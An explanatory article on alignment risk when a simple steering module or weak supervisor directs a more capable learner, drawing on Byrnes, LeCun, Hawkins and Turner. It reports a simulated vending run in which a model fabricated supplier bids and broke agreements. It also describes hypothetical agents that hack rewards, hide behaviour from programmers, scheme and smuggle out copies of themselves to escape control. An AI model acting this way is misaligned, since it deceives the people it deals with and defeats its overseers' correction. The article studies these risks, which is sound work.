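# Alignment risks when the steering component is less capable than the learner it directs

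## What it means for a weaker part to steer a stronger learner

Some AI designs have two parts, a learner and a steering module. The learner acquires knowledge and skill from experience and does the planning. The steering module, which the designers write in advance, shapes what the learner comes to pursue by sending it rewards and other training signals. This module is usually much simpler than the learner. On one account of neuroscience, the human brain has the same layout, with a large learning part and a small, mostly fixed part that directs it. Alignment is the problem of giving an AI the motives its designers intended, and in a two-part system, solving it depends largely on whether the simple part can reliably direct the capable one.

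Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, gives the example of an agent whose designers want it to make money for a company and reward it whenever the company's bank balance goes up. He thinks this is the obvious reward for a programmer to write, and that it would work for a while. An agent of modest ability can raise the balance only by doing roughly what the designers hoped for, such as selling more or spending less. A more capable agent can also take out a loan or break into the bank's website. The reward code checks only the balance, so it rewards a loan as much as sales that bring in the same amount. The same code that worked for the weaker agent therefore fails when the agent has more ways to raise the balance.

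Programmers can respond with what Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), calls "the usual agent debugging loop", in which they train the agent, watch it, and if it does something unwanted, switch it off, edit the reward and try again. In this case, they might subtract debts from the balance and penalise unauthorised logins. Byrnes credits this loop for much of the success of reward-trained AI so far. He worries about an agent that plans well enough to treat the programmers' next edit as one more obstacle, and so hides whatever would prompt it.

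Something roughly like the bank-balance agent already exists in simulation. The testing company Andon Labs runs a benchmark in which an AI model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. The score is the money balance at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a run reported in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it did so while fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that a rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

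The parallel is loose, though. In an earlier run that TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* covers, the models were told to maximise the final balance, whereas a reward reshapes the learner over time. The simulation still illustrates how much misconduct an objective based only on the balance permits once the agent is good at business.

### How a reward changes later behaviour

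Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, using a number (the reward) that measures how well the learner is doing. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) list its main elements as a reward function, a value function, a policy and, optionally, a model of the environment.

The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a when it finds itself in situation s. Learning consists of adjusting those probabilities so as to increase the return, which is the total reward from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

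return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1.

The reward function is the rule that turns what the steering module detects into the numbers r₁, r₂ and so on. It is usually a tiny part of the program, but it has a large effect. If a programmer flips its sign in a game-playing system, the same learning code learns to lose expertly. Byrnes writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, would emit random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero.

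Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, and so most systems also learn a forecast of reward. This is the value function, or critic. A common way to train it is temporal-difference learning, and Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar. After each step the critic compares its old forecast V(s) with what actually came next, namely the reward r plus the discounted forecast for the new situation s′, and moves part of the way towards it:

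V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the bank-balance agent takes an order, sends an invoice and gets paid, and only the payment brings a reward, of 100. Let the forecasts start at zero, with a learning rate α = 0.5 and a discount factor γ = 0.9. The first time through, the payment exceeds the forecast by 100, so the forecast for "invoice sent" rises to 50. The second time, moving from "order taken" to "invoice sent" exceeds the forecast by 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the forecast for "order taken" rises to 22.5. The value of the payment thus spreads back to the steps that lead to it. The policy changes too, because actions that turn out better than forecast become more likely.

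A world model is the learner's own acquired representation of how things are and what follows from what, and it lets the agent try out a plan in imagination. An agent that has never borrowed money can therefore rate a plan to borrow highly before any reward function has responded to borrowing. Its world model predicts that a loan will raise the balance, and its critic already gives high scores to a rising balance. So in a planning agent the reward function acts indirectly, by training the critic that picks the plan. Byrnes points out that the critic is most prone to error on new ideas, because it can only match pieces of a new thought to older thoughts that did have consequences.

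### The brain as a two-part system

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the human brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its early outputs help the animal no more than chance would and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, and so does an empty flash drive. Byrnes calls the parts that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem, which makes up over 90% of the brain. It includes the cortex and striatum (about 80% of brain volume) and the cerebellum (about 10%). It also includes the hippocampus and amygdala, which he counts as belonging largely to the cortex and striatum. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem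 circuit for detecting an incoming bird that connects directly to another for running away.

The genome still supplies the cortex's learning rules and large-scale wiring, so the cortex is not a blank slate. The steering part can also change somewhat with experience. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive as it wins more fights, and one in the rat raises the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. Byrnes compares the fight circuit to a counter in a computer program. Such a circuit may have as few as one adjustable quantity, while a learning system can have millions.

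On this account, the brain's reward function sits in the steering part and consists of innate drives, such as the badness of pain or the goodness of eating when hungry. Byrnes traces every human desire directly or indirectly to these drives, including compassion and the wish for justice. This is striking because the hypothalamus has no concept of justice. *Inner alignment in the brain* (2020), an earlier essay by Byrnes, describes the learner as storing each concept in an essentially random set of neurons, so the genome cannot specify in advance a connection to the neurons for "debt" or "friend". The central question for anyone who thinks small modules can steer well is how innate circuits might attach to learned concepts anyway.

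The division is Byrnes's synthesis, and people dispute it. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution equips the mind with specialised modules. Byrnes says they would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex starts out more like a network that has already had a first round of training. As far as Byrnes can tell, most neuroscientists have never asked the question in this form.

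Byrnes's evidence is suggestive. Some researchers attribute newborn behaviour mainly to circuits below the cortex. The cortex also looks broadly similar throughout, although its parts do very different jobs, which makes more sense if it applies one learning method to different inputs. But Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from how well the assumption has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is hard for an outsider to check.

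The idea is gaining some support. Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, credits the division to Byrnes and agrees that it bears on alignment. Recent atlases of brain cells show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep structures like the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a 2026 preprint, proposes the learning/steering division as the explanation. A steering part made of many small purpose-built circuits and a learning part made of a few repeated modules would produce that pattern, although variety of cell types is only indirect evidence about which parts learn.

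The engineering problem remains even if the neuroscience turns out to be wrong. Anyone who writes a reinforcement learning program has to write a reward function, and the learner will usually become more capable than that function.

### Senses of "less capable"

"Less capable" covers several different weaknesses, and arguments about steering often slide from one to another.

A steering module may have no world model. The script that reads the bank balance, for example, has no representation of customers or crimes. A steering module may also have coarser senses than the learner. In Byrnes's standard example, fear of spiders, a vision system in the midbrain responds to black scuttling things, while the cortex has a rich category of spiders that also covers pictures and memories of them. A human rater has a world model and good senses but may know less than the learner, for example when checking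 a proof in an unfamiliar field.

The steering part may also have less computation. Even with the same knowledge, two systems are unequal if one can search through a million plans and the other has only a moment to inspect the chosen plan. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) describes a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester grows stronger relative to the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A design has what Garrabrant calls "robustness to relative scale" if it does not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. Finally, a steering module may be slow to change, so that a reward function from the first day of training is still in use after the learner has revised its whole picture of the world.

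A steering component can work well without strategy, memory or the capacity to learn. The code that checks for checkmate in a chess program has none of these, yet no player, however strong, can make it report a false checkmate by playing moves, because the rules define checkmate completely in terms of information the code has. Problems start when designers want something the steering component cannot detect, and then it matters which weakness prevents it from doing so.

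| Argument or question | Weakness that matters most |
|---|---|
| A small fixed module can steer a large learner | No world model and coarse senses, which defenders of the view think good design can work around |
| A simple module cannot constrain a stronger learner | Less knowledge and less computation, with slowness to change making both worse |
| Human-compatible motives are hard to encode | No world model, so nothing in the code stands for human welfare |
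| A strong learner can generalise well from weak supervision | Less knowledge, so some of the training labels are wrong |
| The supervisor must be strengthened | Less knowledge and less computation, which outside help might make up |
| Do more capable learners exploit supervisors more? | Coarse senses and less knowledge, which leave errors to exploit |
| How large a gap can supervision bridge? | Less knowledge and less computation, often rolled into one score |
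| Does steering last? | Slowness to change |

### Built-in modules and outside supervisors

In many AI systems, a supervisor outside the learner acts as the steering module by judging the learner's output. The supervisor may be a human rater, a weaker AI, or a reward model, which is a network that learns to predict human ratings and then scores outputs in the raters' place.

Both arrangements turn a judgement into a training signal, so errors in the judgement affect what the learner learns. If a rater cannot tell a sound proof from one that only looks sound, training rewards looking sound, for the same reason that the bank-balance script rewards loans.

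Human raters and built-in modules differ in what they can use to judge the learner. A human rater understands concepts, such as a loan, that a script reading an account balance does not. But human time is expensive, so raters see only a small sample of what the learner does, while a built-in module can run at every step at almost no cost. Raters can also be persuaded, which a simple script can't be, though an agent might tamper with it. And a supervisor normally sees only the learner's output, while designers can connect a built-in module to signals from inside the learner. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He believes such rewards always lead to badly misaligned agents once the agents are brain-like and powerful, a far stronger claim than most of the field would accept.

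The boundary between a fixed steering module and an outside supervisor is a design choice. In a comment on *Inner alignment in the brain*, a reader objected that a much stronger neocortex could probably deceive or get around the part that trains it. Byrnes shared the worry but replied that the steering part need not be simple. Designers could use less powerful AIs in that role, running faster and in several copies, with tools for inspecting the learner's internals. He was not at all confident that this would work. Most experiments on capability gaps (differences in ability between a learner and whatever steers it) use outside supervisors like these, so their results are less informative about a fixed module with no world model of its own.

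### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

The bank-balance agent misbehaves because its designers wanted honest profit but wrote a reward function that specifies something else. Byrnes calls this a failure of outer alignment, and others call it specification gaming.

A learner can also take the wrong goal from a reward function that was right every time it fired. Imagine that auditors check each of the agent's deals and reward only honest profit, without a single mistake. The agent might come to value honest profit. It might equally come to value passing audits, since the two have never yet come apart. This is a failure of inner alignment, or goal misgeneralisation. (Byrnes takes "inner" and "outer" from a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which used them for a somewhat different setup, in which an automated search produces the learner itself.)

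The explainer *Inner Alignment* describes a toy case in which a maze solver learns to head for the next red door instead of looking for the shortest way through. As long as red doors mark the route, nobody can tell the difference from its score. The explainer concedes that the example is thoroughly contrived. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) addresses a more serious version, in which AI systems trained like today's most capable models acquire internal goals that carry over beyond the situations they met in training.

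Byrnes gives two reasons to expect such errors. First, any history of rewards fits many possible goals, and one of them is always "I like it when the reward signal arrives", which would give the learner a reason to seize control of the signal. Second, the learner can attribute an outcome to the wrong cause. In his example, Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and that person flinches at Jessa from then on.

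A weak supervisor makes it more likely both that the reward is wrong and that the learner learns the wrong goal. If a supervisor meant to penalise lying misses some lies, it penalises only getting caught, so the reward is wrong. If the learner happens to tell no lies during training that the supervisor would have missed, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught produce the same training record. We then can't tell from the record whether the learner has learned to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. Better detection corrects the reward, but it helps with the learned goal only to the extent that it brings up cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

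Byrnes admits that the distinction has limits. If the critic forecast reward perfectly, it would give the highest score to a plan to hack the reward signal, and the agent would carry out that plan. If the critic stays imperfect, its forecasts won't match the reward function, which is what inner misalignment means. He proposes judging each change in the learner by whether it brings the learner closer to what the designers intended, regardless of how it affects the accuracy of the critic's forecasts.

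### The views and the questions that divide them

Some researchers argue that a small, mostly fixed steering module can direct a large learner, and they point to the brain as evidence. Others argue that a simple module cannot constrain a stronger learner for long, because the learner will find whatever the module fails to detect. Views also differ on supervisors. Some researchers expect a strong learner to generalise well from weak supervision, learning what the supervisor meant without copying its mistakes. Others think the supervisor's judgements will keep up with the learner only if the supervisor is strengthened with AI assistance or procedures such as debate.

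These views lead to different expectations on three questions. Does a more capable learner exploit its supervisor's errors more, or does it exploit them less because it better understands what the supervisor intends? How large can the capability gap grow before supervision stops working? And does the steering last if the learner keeps learning during use, so that its picture of the world changes long after it acquired its goals?

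## The view that a small fixed module can steer a large learner

The case for small steering modules starts with animal brains. A young squirrel learns to bury nuts and a young human learns to deceive people, yet the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, attributes this difference in behavior to the steering part, which sends each species' learner different training signals. If he is right, a small, mostly fixed set of circuits already directs the human cortex.

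Those circuits can't directly reward survival and reproduction, which evolution selected for, because these outcomes come too late to teach a young animal anything. Marblestone points out that by the time it learned from them, it would be dead or have failed to mate. The circuits instead reward things that come earlier, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. A designer with a distant goal could likewise reward steps towards it that a simple circuit can detect.

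### Brain volume and cell types

The telencephalon, the front part of the brain, mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, which on Byrnes's account learn from scratch. He gives its share of brain volume in several animals:

| Animal | Telencephalon, share of brain volume |
|---|---|
| Human | 87% |
| Chimpanzee | 79% |
| Certain parrots | 77% |
| Chicken | 51% |
| Crocodile | 45% |
| Frog | 22% |

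The telencephalon, which Byrnes counts as a learner, is about 0.3 times the size of the rest of the brain in a frog and nearly 7 times in a human. (The rest includes the cerebellum, which Byrnes also counts as a learner, so the human steering part is smaller than this ratio suggests.) Byrnes reads the pattern as a sign that flexible, recognisably intelligent behaviour needs a massively enlarged learner. The pattern also suggests that a steering part need not match its learner in size. If it had to, steering should fail in humans, but people still eat when they are hungry and pull their hands out of fires.

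An engineer might reasonably object to relying too heavily on this argument, because volume is a poor measure of ability. By Byrnes's account, the steering part has also become much more elaborate over evolutionary history, and natural selection could retune it whenever the learner changed. A reward function gets no such retuning when someone reuses last year's version to train a learner ten times larger.

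Chen and Macosko, in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, trace the greater variety of neuron types in the steering regions to the way the two parts grow. In the learning regions, the number of neurons can rise by orders of magnitude while the list of types stays roughly constant. In the steering regions, new types accumulate quickly as neurons are added. They describe both patterns as power laws:

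number of types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵇ

with b below 1 for the learning part and above 1 for the steering part.

Swallowing shows why a steering part might need so many cell types. A circuit in the lower brainstem has to work dozens of head muscles in the right order, fit the sequence around breathing so that food stays out of the airway, and adjust to what is in the mouth and stomach. Chen and Macosko count swallowing as one of hundreds of such routines, each with its own inputs, outputs and timing, and so its own specialised cells. The human cortex, by contrast, doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mainly by adding copies of the same units.

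The brain's steering part is small in volume and learns little, but it is more complex than a one-line reward function. Chen and Macosko contrast it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, whose reward function returns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An animal has far more ways to fail than a chess player, and evolution gave it a long list of drives, many of which conflict. Chen and Macosko suggest that today's alignment problem may be one of "architectural under-specification", meaning that engineers are trying to align powerful learners with objectives much less rich than the brain's.

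Their review is not independent support for Byrnes's theory, since they thank him for the inspiration and for help with the writing. A count of cell types can show that the steering regions are complicated, but not that this complexity is what makes steering work. The stimulation experiments they collect are more direct evidence. In rodents, switching on particular groups of cells in these regions produces thirst, itch, nausea or a state like loneliness. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain and hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame and extreme generosity. Small groups of cells can evidently change what an animal wants. But because stimulation activates the cells directly, these experiments don't explain the hard part, how such cells come to respond to the right thoughts in ordinary life.

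### How a simple circuit gets hold of a learned concept

Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work you admire. You feel shame, and on this theory much of that feeling comes from the steering part. But the steering part has no concept of a scientist to respond to. Marblestone treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how symbols connect to the things they stand for.

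Byrnes illustrates his answer with a spider. When the midbrain's crude visual system, the superior colliculus, detects something black scuttling past, you look towards it, your heart speeds up and you flinch, all without help from the cortex. These reactions don't have to be learned, because the genome builds both the detector and the reaction and can wire one to the other.

Meanwhile the cortex is also looking at the spider, and the pattern of neurons that it uses for "spider" is active. Byrnes proposes that the learning part contains many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes input from many neurons in the learner and predicts one signal from the steering part, such as "about to flinch". Connections that help the prediction survive, and the others weaken. The simplest rule that behaves this way is

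forecast = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(actual − forecast)xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if a given pattern in the learner is active and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, α is again the learning rate, and "actual" is 1 if the flinch happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a child meets a spider in a garden shed, with the strengths for "spider" and "shed" both starting at 0 and α = 0.5. Both patterns are active, the forecast is 0, and the child flinches, so both strengths rise to 0.5. The next day the shed is empty. The forecast is 0.5 but the child doesn't flinch, so "shed" drops to 0.25, while "spider", which was inactive, stays at 0.5. Another spider in the shed raises "spider" to 0.625 and "shed" to 0.375, and another empty shed lowers "shed" to about 0.19. If the visits keep alternating, "spider" approaches 1 and "shed" approaches 0, so the predictor learns the right pattern without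 anyone specifying where in the cortex it would be.

The pattern for "spider" is also active when the child hears that a spider is on her back or imagines one in bed. The predictor fires even though the midbrain has detected nothing, and the steering part can act on the forecast. This is useful because your heart can start racing when you learn that a poisonous spider is near, before you see it. A circuit built to detect black scuttling things now also responds to the learner's whole concept of a spider. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes suggests that imagining produces a weaker reaction than expecting because the learner's output is weaker.

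The rule as written would wrongly train away a fear of spiders after an evening of thinking about them with none in sight, because the thoughts would count as a run of failed forecasts. One fix is for the steering part to send a correction only when its own senses detect something definite. Exposure therapy would then work because it supplies real spiders in calm surroundings. Byrnes thinks the learner learns to trigger an "I am safe and calm" reaction just as the spider reaction begins. He also considers a built-in rule that weakens the spider circuit itself whenever calm follows within a few seconds, though he is unsure whether the brain has one.

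Nobody has confirmed the details of this theory. In Byrnes's 2020 version, the steering part rewarded the cortex for producing a reaction before being told to. He later marked this as wrong, and the current version is his third attempt. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

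Still, some findings fit this view. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its main learning centre. This looks more like a set of separately trained predictors than a single reward. (Byrnes guesses that humans have hundreds or thousands.) Songbirds are a closer match. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal.

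No genome contains the song of a particular tutor, so the bird's reward must depend on something it has learned. The spider story relies mainly on this kind of dependence, and in the bird's case recordings support it. Marblestone's interpretation is that the bird does this with something like a Thought Assessor.

### Steering what the learner pays attention to

A steering component can also influence a learner by choosing what it learns from. Newborns turn towards speech sounds and faces, which Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* as hard-wired data curation. The detectors can be very crude. The preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

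A built-in circuit picks out sounds that roughly resemble speech and directs attention to them. The cortex then learns to predict those sounds, as it does with any input. Newborns can distinguish sound contrasts from many languages, and between six and twelve months they get better at those of their own language and worse at the others. The circuit never needs to represent a word, or even which language the family speaks. Byrnes thinks the same drive would be trivial to build into an AI, because it needs only a reasonably accurate classifier for human speech.

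Cues like this can build on each other. Marblestone describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with an innate detector for one object making another move. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so the detector gives the learner a rough set of labelled hands. An innate face detector draws the learner's attention to the eyes, and the learner can then work out where someone is looking by assuming that people tend to look towards hands. Knowing where a parent is looking helps a child attend to the same thing.

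A sceptic might concede that it is hard to see how a learner would exploit a cue of this kind. If the speech detector responds to a barking dog, the child loses only a moment's attention. But this safety comes with a limitation, because the cue determines only what the learner comes to know about. Attention to speech helps explain why nearly all children learn to talk, but not why some of them use speech to comfort people and others to swindle them.

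### LeCun's hard-wired objectives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants to build systems in which a small fixed module steers a large learner. According to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs and a professor at New York University. AMI Labs describes the systems it is developing as "controllable and safe".

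LeCun's design dates from a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central component is a cost module, which produces a single number for the agent's level of discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of this module. The intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and can't be changed by training, covers immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a hard-coded constraint. The critic is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

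The agent plans by trying out sequences of actions in its world model. In the notation of slides by LeCun (2022), it looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise

C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Here, s is the agent's representation of the state of the world, Pred is the world model, and C combines the intrinsic cost with the critic's forecast.

Suppose a kitchen robot has to put a knife away while someone stands beside it. A quick swing of the arm has a task cost of 1, but a hard-wired penalty for swinging a knife near a person adds 50. A slower path around the person has a task cost of 4 and no penalty. The planner compares 51 with 4 and takes the slower path, even if the robot has never hurt anyone and so has never had a penalty to learn from. The fixed module has a more direct role here than in the bank-balance agent, where the reward only trains a critic and the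 critic picks the plan.

LeCun calls such terms guardrails. While still at Meta, he replied on LinkedIn to Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts, naming submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him calling them "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans". He would also add many simple rules, and The Decoder lists "Don't run people over" among his examples.

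The kitchen rule depends on the robot's representation of the state, s, which the robot learns from data. Nobody writing the rule before training can know which part of s will represent a person, just as the genome can't specify which neurons will represent a spider. Designers could train a detector for people and connect the rule to it, but the guardrail would then be only as good as the detector. "Don't run people over" looks manageable this way, but empathy is much harder. Byrnes replied to the 2022 paper in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that the design may lead to AI that is controllable and kind, but only if someone solves the hard technical problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost.

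LeCun's more recent work with Dupoux and Malik keeps the fixed controller but changes where it comes from. Their System M directs one learner that learns by watching and another that learns by acting. It receives a few summary signals, such as prediction error, pain, and the output of pre-wired detectors for things like a direct gaze or a looming object. It never handles images or motor commands. A fixed table determines when the agent explores, plans or acts, and System M can also supply internal rewards.

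Dupoux and colleagues propose to find that table by simulated evolution instead of writing it by hand. Agents live out whole simulated lives, a fitness function scores each life at the end, and the search adjusts the starting design. People would design only the fitness function and the environments. They would not have to specify every drive, but they would also lose direct control over the drives, because they would choose what the search selects for and get whatever drives score well.

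Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but animals act on stand-ins such as play and exploration, which sometimes lead to addiction or self-harm. The three warn that artificial agents with similar internal signals might go wrong in the same way, a risk they call "alignment hacking". They suggest auditing System M and keeping the ability to constrain it, and they think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun is less worried, at least about AI that assists scientists. He says "we will still be their boss", even though such systems may be better than people at solving individual problems.

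### Hawkins's argument that the learner has no goals

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins divides the brain much as Byrnes does. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the cortex builds a model of the world that has no goals or values of its own, and that drives such as survival and reproduction come from what he calls the old brain. An AI that copied the cortex without those drives would therefore have no reason to want power. Hawkins thinks the danger comes from drives that nobody needs to build in, whereas LeCun hopes to make AI safe by hard-wiring the right ones.

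Byrnes grants that each step of this argument looks reasonable, but he objects that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. A company that wants an AI to do things must add something that rates some outcomes above others, and the safety of the complete system depends on what the company adds.

Even a machine meant only to learn may need a steering part. Byrnes expects that a brain-like AI would have to start with a curiosity drive, and perhaps also a drive to attend to people, language or technology. With curiosity alone, it might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. He thinks designers could probably switch curiosity off later, because an experienced agent with some other goal will look for information to help achieve that goal.

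Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. Hawkins hopes that we, meaning the models in our cortices, can free ourselves from the old brain's aims and devote ourselves to knowledge. But a model with no goals can't hope for anything. On Byrnes's account, the wish to understand the universe comes from the steering part, just as hunger does. Hawkins's argument is stronger for a system that only answers questions about what would happen next, but it no longer applies once that system chooses actions.

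### Ends that evolution found and ends that designers choose

Brains show that a mostly fixed module can reliably steer a much larger learner towards some ends. Nearly every child learns a language, avoids pain and seeks company, even in cultures with very different ideas. An engineer, however, has to choose the end first and then write a module that produces it, which evolution never had to do. Natural selection kept whichever circuits led to more descendants in the environments of the time, and the results can fail when the environment changes. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier, but the caribou still leave on the old date.

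It is also hard to predict where an innate drive will lead. Byrnes traces laughter to a circuit that responds to mild signs of danger when an animal is otherwise safe, as in play fighting, and researchers have found such circuits by tickling rats. In a baby, the trigger might be peekaboo. As the child's concepts develop, a learned predictor attaches the same response to teasing, awkward silences and jokes about tax law. Someone who knew everything about the tickling circuit but nothing about human culture would not have predicted the jokes. Byrnes agrees that it is hard to work out from a brainstem what an adult in a rich country is trying to do.

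Some researchers who accept most of this anatomy think innate drives shape people's values less than Byrnes supposes. They argue that once people have food and shelter, their values come mainly from concepts they absorb from their culture and are only loosely tied to any drive. Byrnes replies that someone who is neither hungry nor cold still cares about status, which he counts as an innate drive as basic as hunger. The two sides could probably agree that a status drive pushes people towards whatever their society admires. But that would make the drive a poor model for designers who want to fix the content of an AI's values beforehand, since the surroundings would determine that content.

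This matters for AI only if developers build machines of this kind. Byrnes and LeCun expect that they will, because both think large language models will fall short of general intelligence. Marblestone acknowledges that if they are wrong, Byrnes's model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety. If they are right, he hopes studying the human steering part will show how to produce helpful motives instead of selfish ones.

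Byrnes, who supplied most of the mechanism, also hopes this approach can work but is less optimistic than LeCun or Hawkins. He expects that developers who take the easiest route will build agents with motives unlike any human's and no basic concern for human welfare, and that these agents will try to escape control once they can. He thinks good drives for an AI may well exist, including some that no animal has. One candidate he lists is a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, though he notes that no one knows how to implement it.

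## The view that a simple module cannot constrain a stronger learner

Byrnes is pessimistic about every steering module that anyone currently knows how to write. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts that brain-like AI will be "egregiously misaligned and scheming" unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. This is compatible with his view of the brain, because he thinks its steering part relies on methods that engineers haven't yet copied. Others are similarly pessimistic because of arguments from statistics or control theory. The arguments are best considered separately, since some are much stronger than others and a good reply to one may not answer the rest.

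### Pointing to a concept that doesn't exist yet

A few lines of code can reward an agent for eating sugar, because a sensor can detect sugar. Nobody knows how to write equivalent code for human flourishing. The learner may eventually acquire a concept of flourishing, perhaps a better one than its designers have. But the designers can't know in advance which part of the trained network will represent it, as with the concept of a person in LeCun's kitchen robot.

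In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines a team that has settled its ethics and written them up in a 700-page book. He thinks nobody knows how to turn that book into code that outputs a reward. Researchers instead look for something they can measure and hope it is close enough to what they want. For example, they can easily reward an AI for winning a debate, but nobody can write a reward for "telling me the right answer" to a question whose answer they don't know.

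Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, applies the same reasoning to evolution in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose you want to make an AI value trees by rewarding it according to how many trees its world model contains. You can't write a program in advance that will find the tree concept inside a network that hasn't learned it yet. Turner argues that the genome likewise can't specify a brain circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes you afraid, or one that detects thoughts of cheating on your partner. It can specify a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable places.

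A built-in circuit could find everyone's concept of a person if that concept formed in roughly the same spot in each brain. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organised quite differently, so a circuit that looked in the usual spot would miss their concept of a person. If caring about others depended on that circuit, blind people would care less about others. Turner put the chance that evolution found some cleverer way to detect such thoughts at under 4%, then at 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and finally at 3%.

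Readers of the essay suggested two ways around the problem. The first is "proxy matching", in which a crude built-in detector only has to pick out roughly the right thing while the learned concept is forming. A newly hatched chick, for example, follows any large object that moves and stays nearby. This is almost always a parent, and the chick soon learns to recognise that parent. The second suggestion is that bodies were regulating hunger and danger long before the cortex evolved. The cortex senses this older machinery from the inside, so the concepts it learns are tied to the body's needs from the start.

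Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed the older machinery, but doubted that this machinery gives the genome access to abstract concepts. Turner pointed out that imprinting begins with something the chick can see, so the genome doesn't need to access a hidden concept. It is much harder to think of a crude detector for "someone is cheating me".

This argument shows that a designer can't name a learned concept in advance, but not that a simple module can't get a learner to value what the concept refers to. Turner finds it encouraging because people do care about each other. If the genome can't point to the concept of a person, some simple, indirect method must produce that care, and designers might be able to use something similar. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing our innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while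 describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions.

An indirect method still needs a detector that is accurate enough at the right time. An innate fear can be attached to the learned concept of a spider because the midbrain responds to spiders, but it is hard to think of a sensor that would do the same for flourishing. The method can also attach a response to the wrong thing. A chick that first sees a human, or even a glider, may imprint on it, and nothing in the circuit detects the mistake.

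Byrnes expects a very capable learner to understand what its designers meant, but he thinks it may not care. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive, prove that they created us, and explain that they meant us to eat our children. We would understand them and still refuse. Designers could reward the learner for adopting their intentions, say by pressing a button whenever it does what they mean. But then it might come to value the button presses, and Byrnes suggests that it could end up torturing people to get the button pressed.

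### Lying and getting caught

Even with a lie detector that is usually right, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes assumes that the reward ignores what the learner is thinking, that the detector sometimes misses, and that the learner is good enough to notice the pattern. He concludes that such a learner will come to like breaking rules whenever it can get away with it. In his main example, an AI in a lab would love to smuggle out a copy of itself to gather money and power elsewhere.

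Once the detector has missed some of the learner's lies, the wrong motive, "avoid getting caught", fits the training record better than "avoid lying", because it predicts all of the rewards rather than most of them.

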